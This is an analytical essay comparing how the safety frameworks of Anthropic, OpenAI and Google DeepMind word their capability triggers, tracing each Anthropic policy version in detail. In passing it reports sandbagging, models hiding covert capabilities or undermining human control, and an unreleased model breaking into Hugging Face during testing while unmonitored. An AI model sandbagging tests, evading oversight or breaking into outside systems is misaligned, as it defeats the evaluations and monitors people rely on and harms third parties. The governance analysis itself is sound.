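# Rule-in and rule-out triggers in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2023 to 2025

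## What the frameworks decide and the two ways to word a trigger

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer publishes the safeguards it will require if its frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, have certain dangerous capabilities. These capabilities could contribute to harm on a very large scale, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon or by automating cyberattacks. Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, and protecting its weights (the trained model's numerical parameters) from theft.

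The first such policy appeared in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies that had published one. The three with the longest record are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory and the maker of Gemini, has the Frontier Safety Framework.

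The companies wrote these policies for themselves, and Anthropic (2026) still called its own "voluntary" when announcing the third version. But California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework of this kind and comply with it, so the exact wording probably matters more than it did in 2023.

### From a test to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates the basic procedure. It sets capability thresholds, which are described levels of dangerous ability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. A model crosses one of these thresholds if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, where "counterfactual" means beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI's staff test a new model with, among other things, expert-written questions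 on the stages of producing a biological weapon, including troubleshooting the laboratory work. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the scores alongside other evidence and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model outside the company, and must secure the weights to a set standard.

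The required safeguards depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Test scores alone don't determine this, so somebody has to judge whether they amount to a crossing.

Each developer names its thresholds differently. Since April 2025, OpenAI has used two, High and Critical. High covers capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and a High model needs safeguards before release. Critical covers capabilities that open a new kind of route, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. In OpenAI's first framework, the same words named the top two of four risk levels. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Anthropic pairs its thresholds with numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Since October 2024, ASLs have referred to sets of safeguards rather than to models, so ASL-3 is a standard of protection that a model may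 require.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains why developers test for capabilities even though their concern is harm. Estimates of risk would in theory be the best basis for a decision, but they are still highly unreliable. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is easy to measure and forecast but is a poor indicator of danger, so the paper recommends using it only as a first filter. Capabilities track risk better than compute does and are easier to assess than risk itself. In some frameworks, developers still use effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, to decide when they must test a model again.

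### The versions

All three developers have revised their frameworks, some often. The Anthropic dates below come from Anthropic's public change log (2026) and, for the July 2026 version, from the text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The Google DeepMind dates come from the version history in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI issued its first version as the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

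| Date | Developer | Version |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | 1.0 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Beta |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 1.0 |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | 2.0 |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | 2.0 |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | 2.1 |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | 2 |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | 2.2 |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | 3.0 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | 3.0 |
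| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic | 3.1 |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | 3.1 |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic | 3.2 |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic | 3.3 |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | 3.4 |

Anthropic described versions 2.1 and 2.2 as minor and version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite. Version 3.0 added published safety roadmaps and Risk Reports covering all of Anthropic's deployed models. Versions 3.1 to 3.3 mostly clarified or revised particular thresholds and provided for outside review of the Risk Reports.

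OpenAI's position is unsettled. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that on 18 August 2026 the company announced a rewrite of its framework, which it thought no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still applied the existing framework and designated a model, Astra, as Critical for the first time. At the end of that month, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices for documenting the safety of training runs.

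### Rule-in, rule-out and the default

A developer can commit to strengthening safeguards in two ways. Under a rule-in trigger, it must strengthen them once evidence shows that the model has crossed the threshold. Under a rule-out trigger, it must strengthen them unless evidence shows that the model has not crossed it. METR quotes an example of rule-in wording from Amazon, which will apply safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" a crossing. Anthropic adopted a rule-out trigger in October 2024, under which it must act as though the model has crossed the threshold unless evidence shows otherwise. Other industries have long placed the burden of proof as a rule-out trigger does. In aviation and nuclear power, developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) notes that a safety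 case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until there is a convincing argument that it is safe.

The two rules often lead to the same action. Both require the developer to act when the evidence plainly shows that a model has crossed the threshold, and neither does when the evidence plainly shows that the model falls short. They differ only when the evidence is inconclusive. The default is the level of safeguards that applies in that case. A change to a framework tightens the default if inconclusive evidence leads to stronger safeguards than before, and loosens it if the same evidence leads to weaker ones.

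An invented example shows how wide the gap can be. A developer sets its threshold at 50% success on a large set of dangerous tasks. Trials are expensive, so it tries the model on only 20 of them. The result is an estimate of the rate the model would reach on the whole set, and a 95% confidence interval expresses how rough the estimate is: broadly, it is the range of true rates that fit the observed score. The Wilson interval is a version that behaves well in small samples. For an observed rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96, it runs between the two values of

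(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

| Successes in 20 | 95% interval | Crossing of the 50% threshold | Safeguards under rule-in | Safeguards under rule-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 3% to 30% | ruled out | unchanged | unchanged |
| 8 | about 22% to 61% | inconclusive | unchanged | stronger |
| 17 | about 64% to 95% | ruled in | stronger | stronger |

For the model with 8 successes, whether the trigger is met depends only on its wording. The same is true of every score from 6 to 14, nine of the 21 possible scores, because each gives an interval that includes 50%. More trials would narrow the interval. With 80 successes in 200 tasks, the same 40% rate, it would be about 33% to 47%, and the developer could rule out a crossing.

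Two more terms belong to the inconclusive zone. A precautionary classification is a decision to treat a model as having crossed a threshold without definitive evidence that it has. A rule-out trigger compels that decision when the evidence is inconclusive, while a rule-in trigger leaves the developer free to make it or not. An affirmative case is a written argument, with evidence, that a model is far enough below a threshold, and it is how a developer under a rule-out trigger earns the right to keep its existing safeguards. (Anthropic has also used the phrase for a different argument, about how it has mitigated the risks of misaligned models.)

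### Why results so often fall in the middle

If small samples were the only difficulty, developers could buy their way out with more trials. Other doubts remain however many trials they run.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability in a test, for example by fine-tuning it or writing better prompts. If testers do this poorly, the model will score below what it can do, so OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Anthropic, reviewing its first year under its policy, admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the model makes many attempts and testers keep the best, though it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. OpenAI also lists sandbagging as a worry, meaning that a model performs differently under test than in real use. Such errors mostly make a model look less capable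 than it is. A high score on a hard test is therefore fairly good evidence of ability, whereas a low score may come from a weak model or from weak testing. Poor elicitation thus weakens a claim that a model is below a threshold more than a claim that it is above, and a developer needs to show that a model is below a threshold only if it has accepted a rule-out trigger.

Tests are also proxies, because nobody can responsibly check whether a novice with a chatbot will produce a working pathogen. Testers check pieces of the task instead. A model might answer questions about laboratory technique very well and still be of little use to a beginner in the lab. OpenAI describes its automated tests as proxies and gives each an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that indicates the model may have crossed a capability threshold.

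The thresholds are mostly stated in words, and no score corresponds exactly to "meaningful" assistance. In early 2026, Anthropic's threshold for AI research proved ambiguous. It described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noted that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities advance or the productivity of researchers, and version 3.1 specified the advance in capabilities. A model could plausibly do one without the other, so for some models the choice of reading would have decided whether they met the threshold.

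The problem seems to be growing. Anthropic determined in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI research threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out" a crossing was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI reached a firm conclusion two weeks later, and a rule-in trigger alone would have required nothing of it in the meantime.

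### The safety buffer

A developer can make a rule-in trigger more cautious by adding a safety buffer, which is a margin between the test result that triggers action and the capability level that concerns the developer. In the invented example, the developer could keep 50% as the level of concern but strengthen safeguards whenever a model succeeds on 6 or more of the 20 tasks. The model with 8 successes would then trigger action. This threshold triggers action at the same scores as the rule-out trigger, because 6 is the lowest score whose interval reaches 50%.

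Buffers also allow for models improving between tests. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which are test results that warn that a model may be near a CCL. It says they allow for the possibility that a model reaches the CCL before the next assessment. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer" for a similar purpose.

However, a buffer guards only against errors the developer anticipated when choosing its size. Suppose the model succeeds on 3 of 20 tasks, and the testers later find that they left out a standard prompting technique. The score is below the buffered threshold of six, so the rule-in trigger requires nothing. Under a rule-out trigger, the developer would no longer have a valid showing, and the stronger safeguards would apply until it had one. Choosing the buffer's size is also hard. Anthropic conceded in October 2024 that its techniques could not give "confident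 buffer predictions" and that it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions.

A rule-out trigger, or a rule-in trigger with a wide buffer, will sometimes impose burdensome restrictions on a harmless model, and this will happen more often when the tests are worse. A rule-in trigger without a buffer will sometimes leave a dangerous model with too little protection. Which mistake is worse depends on the harm in question and on how much the safeguards get in the way of legitimate users.

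### Five questions to put to any version

The trigger's wording is only part of what determines how strict a framework is. Five questions bring out the rest.

1. What triggers action? It may be a test score, a forecast, expert judgement or a mixture. Caution can also sit inside the threshold. Google DeepMind's level for stealth and situational awareness describes abilities at which it "cannot rule out" that a model would significantly undermine human control.

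2. What happens when the evidence is inconclusive? Some developers state the default outright. Elsewhere a reader has to infer it from the options open to the people deciding. OpenAI's advisory group, for example, can find that a model has crossed, find that it has not, or recommend deeper research.

3. When must the developer test a model at all? The strictest trigger does nothing for a model that nobody tests. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release and reassesses later versions only after a material gain in capability, and it may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. OpenAI covers every frontier model it plans to release and some agents that it uses only internally.

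4. Who decides? At OpenAI the advisory group recommends, and the chief executive or a delegate decides, if necessary without the group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

5. What may lower the safeguards? OpenAI may reduce its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, provided that it says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security than it recommends if that matches what others apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. A clause like this can undo much of what a strict trigger achieves.

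### What a text can show

A framework is good evidence of what a developer promised on a given date, and comparing two versions shows which promises changed. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) closely examines which actions OpenAI's wording requires and which it only encourages or allows. Its conclusion is about guarantees, though, and a company may do more or less than it has guaranteed.

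Anthropic's first-year review found that the company had finished its most recent round of tests three days after its deadline, and that in one domain it had not designed the tests to establish the buffer its policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders know of them because Anthropic published the review. Developers can also do more than their policies require, and Anthropic added a sentence in version 3.1 to make clear that it may pause development even where its policy does not require it.

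The largest gap between a company's written framework and its conduct may arise before anyone applies a trigger. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

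## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: from a triggering test to a required showing

Since 2023 Anthropic has used three rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. At first it relied on tests that it had set to trigger early. From October 2024 it had to show that any substantially more capable model was still well below every threshold, or else strengthen its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that requirement. It now publishes a risk assessment, and its executives decide how to respond.

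### Version 1.0: a test with a margin

In version 1.0, Anthropic applied its safety levels to models as well as to safeguards. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning that the model showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but did not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would belong at ASL-3 if, immediately or after extra work costing less than 1% as much as its training, it either substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophic misuse, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow, or showed early signs of replicating itself without human help.

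Only self-replication had a numerical trigger. Anthropic listed five example tasks, such as planting a backdoor in an open-source language model, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and the test triggered if the model passed at least half of the tasks. The one-in-ten rule made the test quite sensitive. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, it will pass a given task about 65% of the time and at least three of the five about 77% of the time. Anthropic was still developing its tests for misuse with biosecurity experts.

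Anthropic aimed for a safety buffer of 6x in effective compute, so that a model would trigger the test with a sixth of the effective compute at which the feared capability would appear. It also promised to test after every 4x increase in effective compute, even partway through a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

Suppose the test triggers at 1 unit of effective compute and the feared level is at 6. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just before it reaches 1, say at 0.99, so the test does not trigger and training continues. Anthropic must test again by the time the model has grown fourfold, to 3.96 units. The test then triggers while the model is still short of the feared level by a factor of about 1.5. With an interval of 8x, the same model could have reached 7.92 units, well past the feared level, before the next test.

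That factor of 1.5 had to cover every other error, including weak elicitation and the training that continues while staff run the tests. If elicitation is so weak that the test triggers only at *e* units instead of at 1, a model that just misses the trigger isn't tested again until about 4*e* units. The scheme works only if 4*e* is less than 6, so *e* must stay below 1.5.

| Elicitation shortfall (*e*) | Test triggers at | Near miss next tested by | Feared level |
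|---|---|---|---|
| none (1) | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 1.5x | 1.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 2x | 2 | 8 | 6 |

A 2x shortfall is plausible. Anthropic later informally estimated that improvements made after initial training are worth about 3x a year. At that rate, a team whose methods were eight months behind the best would fall short by about 2x.

No one could confirm that the buffer was 6x either, because that required knowing how much extra effective compute separates a model that passes half the tasks from one that is dangerous. Anthropic called the 50% mark a conservative choice to implement the buffer, but gave no calculation connecting the two. It also acknowledged that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do.

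### What happened after a trigger

If a test triggered, the next step depended on whether the next level's containment measures were ready. These were mostly security measures against theft of the weights. If they were ready, Anthropic had to activate them before training continued. If not, it had to pause training and analyse the model, with three possible findings:

- The test was too cautious, meaning that its buffer was larger than 6x, and Anthropic had confirmed that the model was neither at the next level of risk nor close to it. Anthropic would then write new tests and revise the policy, with the approval of its board, before resuming training.
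- The model was close to the next level. Training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
- The model had already passed into the next level. Anthropic would lock down access to the weights immediately, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic had a separate plan for a model already on sale that turned out to be more capable than the tests had suggested. It would stop supplying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks, but it expected that it would not have to withdraw the model in most cases.

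Anthropic did not specify what would happen if the analysis was inconclusive. But training could resume only if the safeguards were ready or Anthropic had confirmed that the model was not close to the next level, so an inconclusive analysis would have kept training paused until the safeguards were ready. After a trigger, then, the burden of proof lay with Anthropic.

Before a trigger, Anthropic had no such burden. If a model passed two of the five tasks, Anthropic could carry on under its existing safeguards. It promised that a person would read the records of failed attempts to catch failures caused by poor testing. But if staff were still unsure whether the model had failed because it was weak or because the testing was poor, the policy did not require them to act. Version 1.0 therefore used a rule-in trigger with a buffer, and applied a strict rule-out test only after a model had met that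 trigger.

### Version 2.0: the required showing

Anthropic's October 2024 policy reversed the earlier approach by requiring the company to determine whether the ASL-2 Standard, which then applied to all its models, was still enough. Staff first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a full assessment. If it was, they carried out a comprehensive assessment, in which Anthropic had to establish that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold unless widely accessible techniques for improving it advanced surprisingly fast. This claim covered both the model as it stood and what a moderately resourced group, including one that had stolen the weights, might make of it over the following months.

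The showing had four parts.

1. Threat models. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and most consequential ways in which people could use the model to cause the harm in question. This included who would do it, by what route, and which missing abilities currently hold them back. It also had to argue that no route it had left untested carried a substantial amount of risk. Without this part, a set of low scores might simply concern the wrong tasks.

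2. Evaluations. The tests had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Staff had to explain why the tests came out as they did and check that a low score was due to the model and not to the design of the test.

3. Elicitation. Staff had to demonstrate that they could not get sufficiently useful results out of the model even with the resources of a realistic attacker, such as fine-tuning, expert prompting and software that lets a model use tools. They had to assume that an attacker might steal the weights or get round the safety training, and so had to test versions of the model without that training.

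4. Forecasting. Staff had to estimate, informally, how likely it was that more training and better elicitation would raise the results before the next round of tests. This took over the job of the old buffer, without a number.

Staff set out the result in a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, then decided whether the showing was good enough. If they wanted to release the model, they had to share their decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

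If they found that Anthropic could not make the showing, the rule-out clause applied, and Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would then upgrade to the ASL-3 safeguards and run a further assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4. The glossary likewise defines ASL-3 as what a model needs when Anthropic cannot certify it as suitable for ASL-2.

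Anthropic expected the clause to matter well before any model was plainly dangerous. A footnote describes "a substantial period during which models are not demonstrably close" to a threshold, but Anthropic cannot rule out the risk to its satisfaction and so chooses to implement the safeguards. When the evidence is inconclusive, the default is therefore the stronger standard. Version 1.0 had no equivalent for a model that had not triggered a test. This was a large tightening, and no other change to the policy has strengthened the default as much.

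The strictness of this requirement depended on two senior people at the company, since "to our satisfaction" meant their satisfaction. The policy set no standard for how compelling a case or how strong the evidence had to be. Anthropic promised to seek comments from outside experts, but it said this would probably happen before the decision only for high-stakes issues. Easily satisfied executives could have kept ASL-2 in place for a long time without breaching the policy.

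Version 2.0 required Anthropic to act on weaker evidence of danger, but it made the immediate consequences milder. Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to halt training if a test was triggered and the safeguards were not ready. Under version 2.0, it could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance as ASL-3 but were quicker to put in place, such as blocking some of the model's responses or moving the weights to an isolated network. It would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights only if those measures were inadequate, and it thought this should rarely be necessary. It would still pause the training of any model at least as capable as the one in question until the ASL-3 Security Standard was in place.

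### What the same revision loosened

Version 2.0 removed the fixed tests and the 6x buffer. Outsiders lost a criterion they could check, since scores show whether a model passed half the listed tasks, but whether a threshold is "sufficiently" distant is a matter of opinion. The change also made it easier for Anthropic to continue training a model that would have triggered the old test but that staff believe is still well short of dangerous. Under version 1.0, Anthropic could have made that argument only after pausing training, and it would then have had to write new tests and get the board's approval for a revised policy. Under version 2.0, it makes the argument in a Capability Report and continues. The revision therefore loosened the rule for models that score high but fall short of the real threshold, although it tightened the rule for models that score low for unclear reasons.

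Anthropic also lengthened the calendar trigger for testing from three months to six, while the effective-compute trigger stayed at 4x. If improvements after training multiply a model's effective compute by 3 each year, they multiply it by about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. Training can also add just under 4x without reaching the compute trigger. If the two gains are multiplied, a model that narrowly missed the old trigger could have reached about 5.3 before the next test under the three-month rule and about 6.9 under the six-month rule, on the scale where the feared level lies at 6. The calculation is rough, because it relies on an informal estimate and assumes that the two kinds of gain multiply, but it suggests that Anthropic could not have kept the old buffer and doubled the interval. Anthropic blamed the shorter interval for rushed testing, and better tests might make up for some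 of the lost frequency, but taken alone the change loosens the policy.

A model that is not "notably more capable" needs no further testing. If Anthropic trains a model with three times the effective compute of the last one it fully assessed and releases it five months later, it does not have to make a new showing, and the ASL-2 Standard continues to apply. The Responsible Scaling Officer may still order a full assessment. The gap is limited because each model is compared with the last one that had a full assessment, so a series of small steps cannot add up to more than 4x unnoticed. Version 1.0 did not commit Anthropic to testing at smaller steps in compute either. Apart from the longer calendar interval, the rule leaves the default unchanged, but it limits the rule-out clause to models that reach a full assessment.

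The autonomous replication trigger became a checkpoint. In version 1.0, passing half of a set of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours would have triggered the ASL-3 response. In version 2.0, once a model can do a wide range of software engineering tasks of that length, Anthropic tests for more advanced capabilities and publishes an update on its progress. By that point Anthropic also "aims" to have met the ASL-3 Security Standard, or to be close to meeting it. Anthropic had come to think that the original level of ability did not require ASL-3. Whether or not that view was right, this was a clear loosening, because similar evidence now had a weaker consequence.

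In partial exchange, version 2.0 introduced a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it can do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher or dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of average 2018 to 2024 progress in one year. It estimated yearly gains of 4.2x from more training compute, 2.8x from better algorithms and 3x from improvements after training, which multiply to about 35x. Two years of progress in one would therefore be 35 squared, or about 1,200x, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000x. The threshold extended the policy to a risk that version 1.0 had mentioned only in its early thoughts on ASL-4, and it requires far more capability than the old replication test did.

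Version 2.0 of the policy loosened its treatment of cyberattacks. The ASL-3 definition in version 1.0 covered catastrophic misuse of any kind, and Anthropic planned tests for both weapons and cyberattacks. In version 2.0, the only misuse threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic moved cyber operations to a list of capabilities for "ongoing assessment", with testing either before or after release. The clause about acting as though a model has crossed a threshold therefore doesn't apply to cyberattacks, because they have no threshold.

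In a footnote to version 1.0, Anthropic excluded other companies' models from the baseline for measuring risk, because the fact that other models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Version 1.0 did allow Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

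A footnote in version 2.0 goes considerably further. If another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that poses a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The rival no longer has to be a rogue state, and Anthropic no longer has to consult any government before acting. The footnote loosens the policy and could have undone the rule-out clause, because Anthropic could have responded to a reckless competitor by lowering the safeguards that an inconclusive result required. Anthropic kept the footnote in versions 2.1 and 2.2.

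### Versions 2.1 and 2.2: the trigger and the tier behind it

An inconclusive result leads to weaker safeguards if Anthropic relaxes either the trigger or the standard that the trigger brings into force. In 2025 it left the four-part showing and the "act as though" clause unchanged, but changed the list of thresholds and the content of the higher tiers.

Version 2.1, of March 2025, has four thresholds where version 2.0 had two.

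| Threshold in version 2.1 | Capability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 Deployment and Security Standards |
| CBRN-4 | substantially helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes | ASL-4 standards expected |
| AI R&D-4 | fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher | ASL-3 Security Standard, plus a written case that Anthropic has mitigated the risks from misaligned models |
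| AI R&D-5 | dramatically accelerating AI progress | at least the ASL-4 Security Standard |

CBRN-3 is the old weapons threshold, now numbered, and CBRN-4 is new. Anthropic described CBRN-4 as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to come close to a world-class state bioweapons team. Under version 2.0, a model that moved up to ASL-3 needed a follow-up assessment against higher thresholds that Anthropic had not yet written. From version 2.1, Anthropic had a defined threshold to rule out in the follow-up and had to use the same four-part procedure to do so, which tightened the trigger for the higher tier.

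However, if Anthropic had been unable to rule out CBRN-4, the clause would have held it to a standard that did not yet exist. Anthropic said only that it "expected" CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 standards and that it would explain later what those involved. It did promise to identify the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold.

Version 2.1 split the AI research threshold in two and required stronger security for one part, but the capabilities that triggered a requirement stayed the same. Under version 2.0, a model met the single threshold if it could either automate a junior researcher's job or accelerate progress, and both required at least the ASL-3 Security Standard. Version 2.1 raised the minimum for acceleration to ASL-4, which is meant to protect model weights from theft by state-level attackers.

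Anthropic could rule out both AI research thresholds by showing that a model could not yet do a wide range of the two-to-eight-hour software tasks. The inference is reasonable, because a model that cannot manage a day's programming cannot do a researcher's whole job and will certainly not double the pace of the field. While models failed this checkpoint, it served as a buffer and let staff skip a much harder measurement. Passing it shows neither that a model can replace a researcher nor that it cannot, so once a model passed, Anthropic had to produce direct evidence, which became steadily harder to find with later models. "A wide range" also has no number, unlike the old 50% mark, so there was room for argument about when a model had passed. Version 2.0 already contained this checkpoint, so its reappearance did not make the default stricter or looser.

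In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to defining its tests for each safety level before it first trained a model at the level below, so it could not have trained an ASL-3 model until it had tests for ASL-4. Version 2.1 replaced this with a promise to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is a mild loosening, because the review runs alongside the upgrade and training need not wait for it. The change mattered less than it might have because the same version defined CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5.

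Version 2.2, of May 2025, changed one footnote, about employees who might steal model weights. The ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to protect against most attackers, including criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded anyone a state has compromised and all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. The standard still covered insiders without such access, who are presumably the least able to steal the weights. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people getting round a model's safety training.

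Version 2.2 did not change the trigger. If Anthropic could not rule out that a model had reached CBRN-3, the model still needed ASL-3 protection. But the new version relaxed the ASL-3 requirements, so an inconclusive result now led to somewhat weaker safeguards. This loosened the default only narrowly, because it did not change the deployment safeguards, which address the misuse that Anthropic considered the main danger.

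### Version 3.0: the clause goes

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, omits both the "act as though" clause and the four-part showing. Anthropic had not restored either by version 3.4, the latest version, dated July 2026.

A three-column table replaces them, listing capability thresholds, Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations contain the demanding language. At the lowest weapons threshold, for example, a developer "should make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. But Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because it doubted that one company's restraint would make the world safer if others carried on.

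Even as recommendations, these arguments differ from the showing required by version 2.0, under which Anthropic had to argue that a model lacked a capability. In version 3.0 the argument is mostly about a model that has the capability, and the developer has to explain why its safeguards will contain the danger. Doubt about the safeguards counts against the developer, but the policy states no consequence for doubt about whether the model has reached the threshold.

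The AI research threshold is also worded as a rule-in trigger. Under version 3.0 it applied "at the point where we determine" that a model could compress two years of progress into one, and under version 3.4 Anthropic considers it met "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds. If Anthropic cannot determine whether a model qualifies, the threshold is not met.

The threshold for sabotage is an exception, because it keeps some of the rule-out approach for misaligned models. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and enough autonomy to make it "plausible" that they could carry out sabotage with catastrophic results later on. The definition is cautious, since a plausible risk is enough to reach the threshold. Anthropic added that the case for safety can rest largely on the limits of a model's abilities while the risk is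 "merely plausible", but will need more support as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

Anthropic's own commitments vary by row of the table. For the familiar weapons threshold, it firmly commits to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections it adopted under the earlier policy, so an inconclusive result there should change little while those protections are in place. For novel chemical and biological weapons, the successor to CBRN-4, it plans protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses, although version 2.1 had led readers to expect ASL-4. Security able to withstand well-resourced attackers now appears only among the recommendations. Automating an entry-level researcher's job no longer has its own threshold, and the lowest threshold for AI research concerns the work of large, top-tier teams. The table has no row for cyberattacks, or for radiological and nuclear weapons.

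Anthropic relies on Risk Reports for everything the table leaves open, and must publish one every three to six months. In each report it must discuss whether it believes it has crossed any thresholds, describe its safeguards, and explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide on any consequences for training and release. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals already posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it explicitly. This formal procedure is an improvement on the old footnote about competitors, which used only the words "might decide".

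Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example. Anthropic bases its argument about misaligned models in high-stakes settings on eight claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment that it does not know about is very unlikely. Another is that, if such misalignment did exist, Anthropic's precautions would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Readers can examine and dispute such an argument, which is more than most companies offer. But the policy does not specify how weak the argument would have to be before Anthropic had to hold a model back.

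Version 3.0 also drops the old testing schedule, including the 4x rule. Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a newly released model if it "determines" that the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Version 3.0 improves on its predecessors in one respect, since Risk Reports must also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, including any it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

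Version 3.0 considerably loosened the default in version 2.2, which required Anthropic to act when it was uncertain. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must write about its uncertainty, and its executives then decide what they think is best.

### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to version 3.0 contains the firmest remaining commitments to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, those that meet the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one, it will require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and it will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same kind of strong argument, it will match or exceed their level of safety, delaying if necessary.

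Both promises are also rule-in triggers, but they depend on evidence about other companies. Suppose Anthropic has built a highly capable model and cannot tell whether a rival is six months or two years behind. It lacks clear evidence that it is alone, so the promise for a company in the lead does not apply. If it also cannot tell how good the rival's safeguards are, the promise to match them does not apply either. Anthropic conceded that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in and will have to use its judgement. Because AI companies keep much about their unreleased models secret, Anthropic will probably be uncertain most of the time, and neither promise requires a delay when it is.

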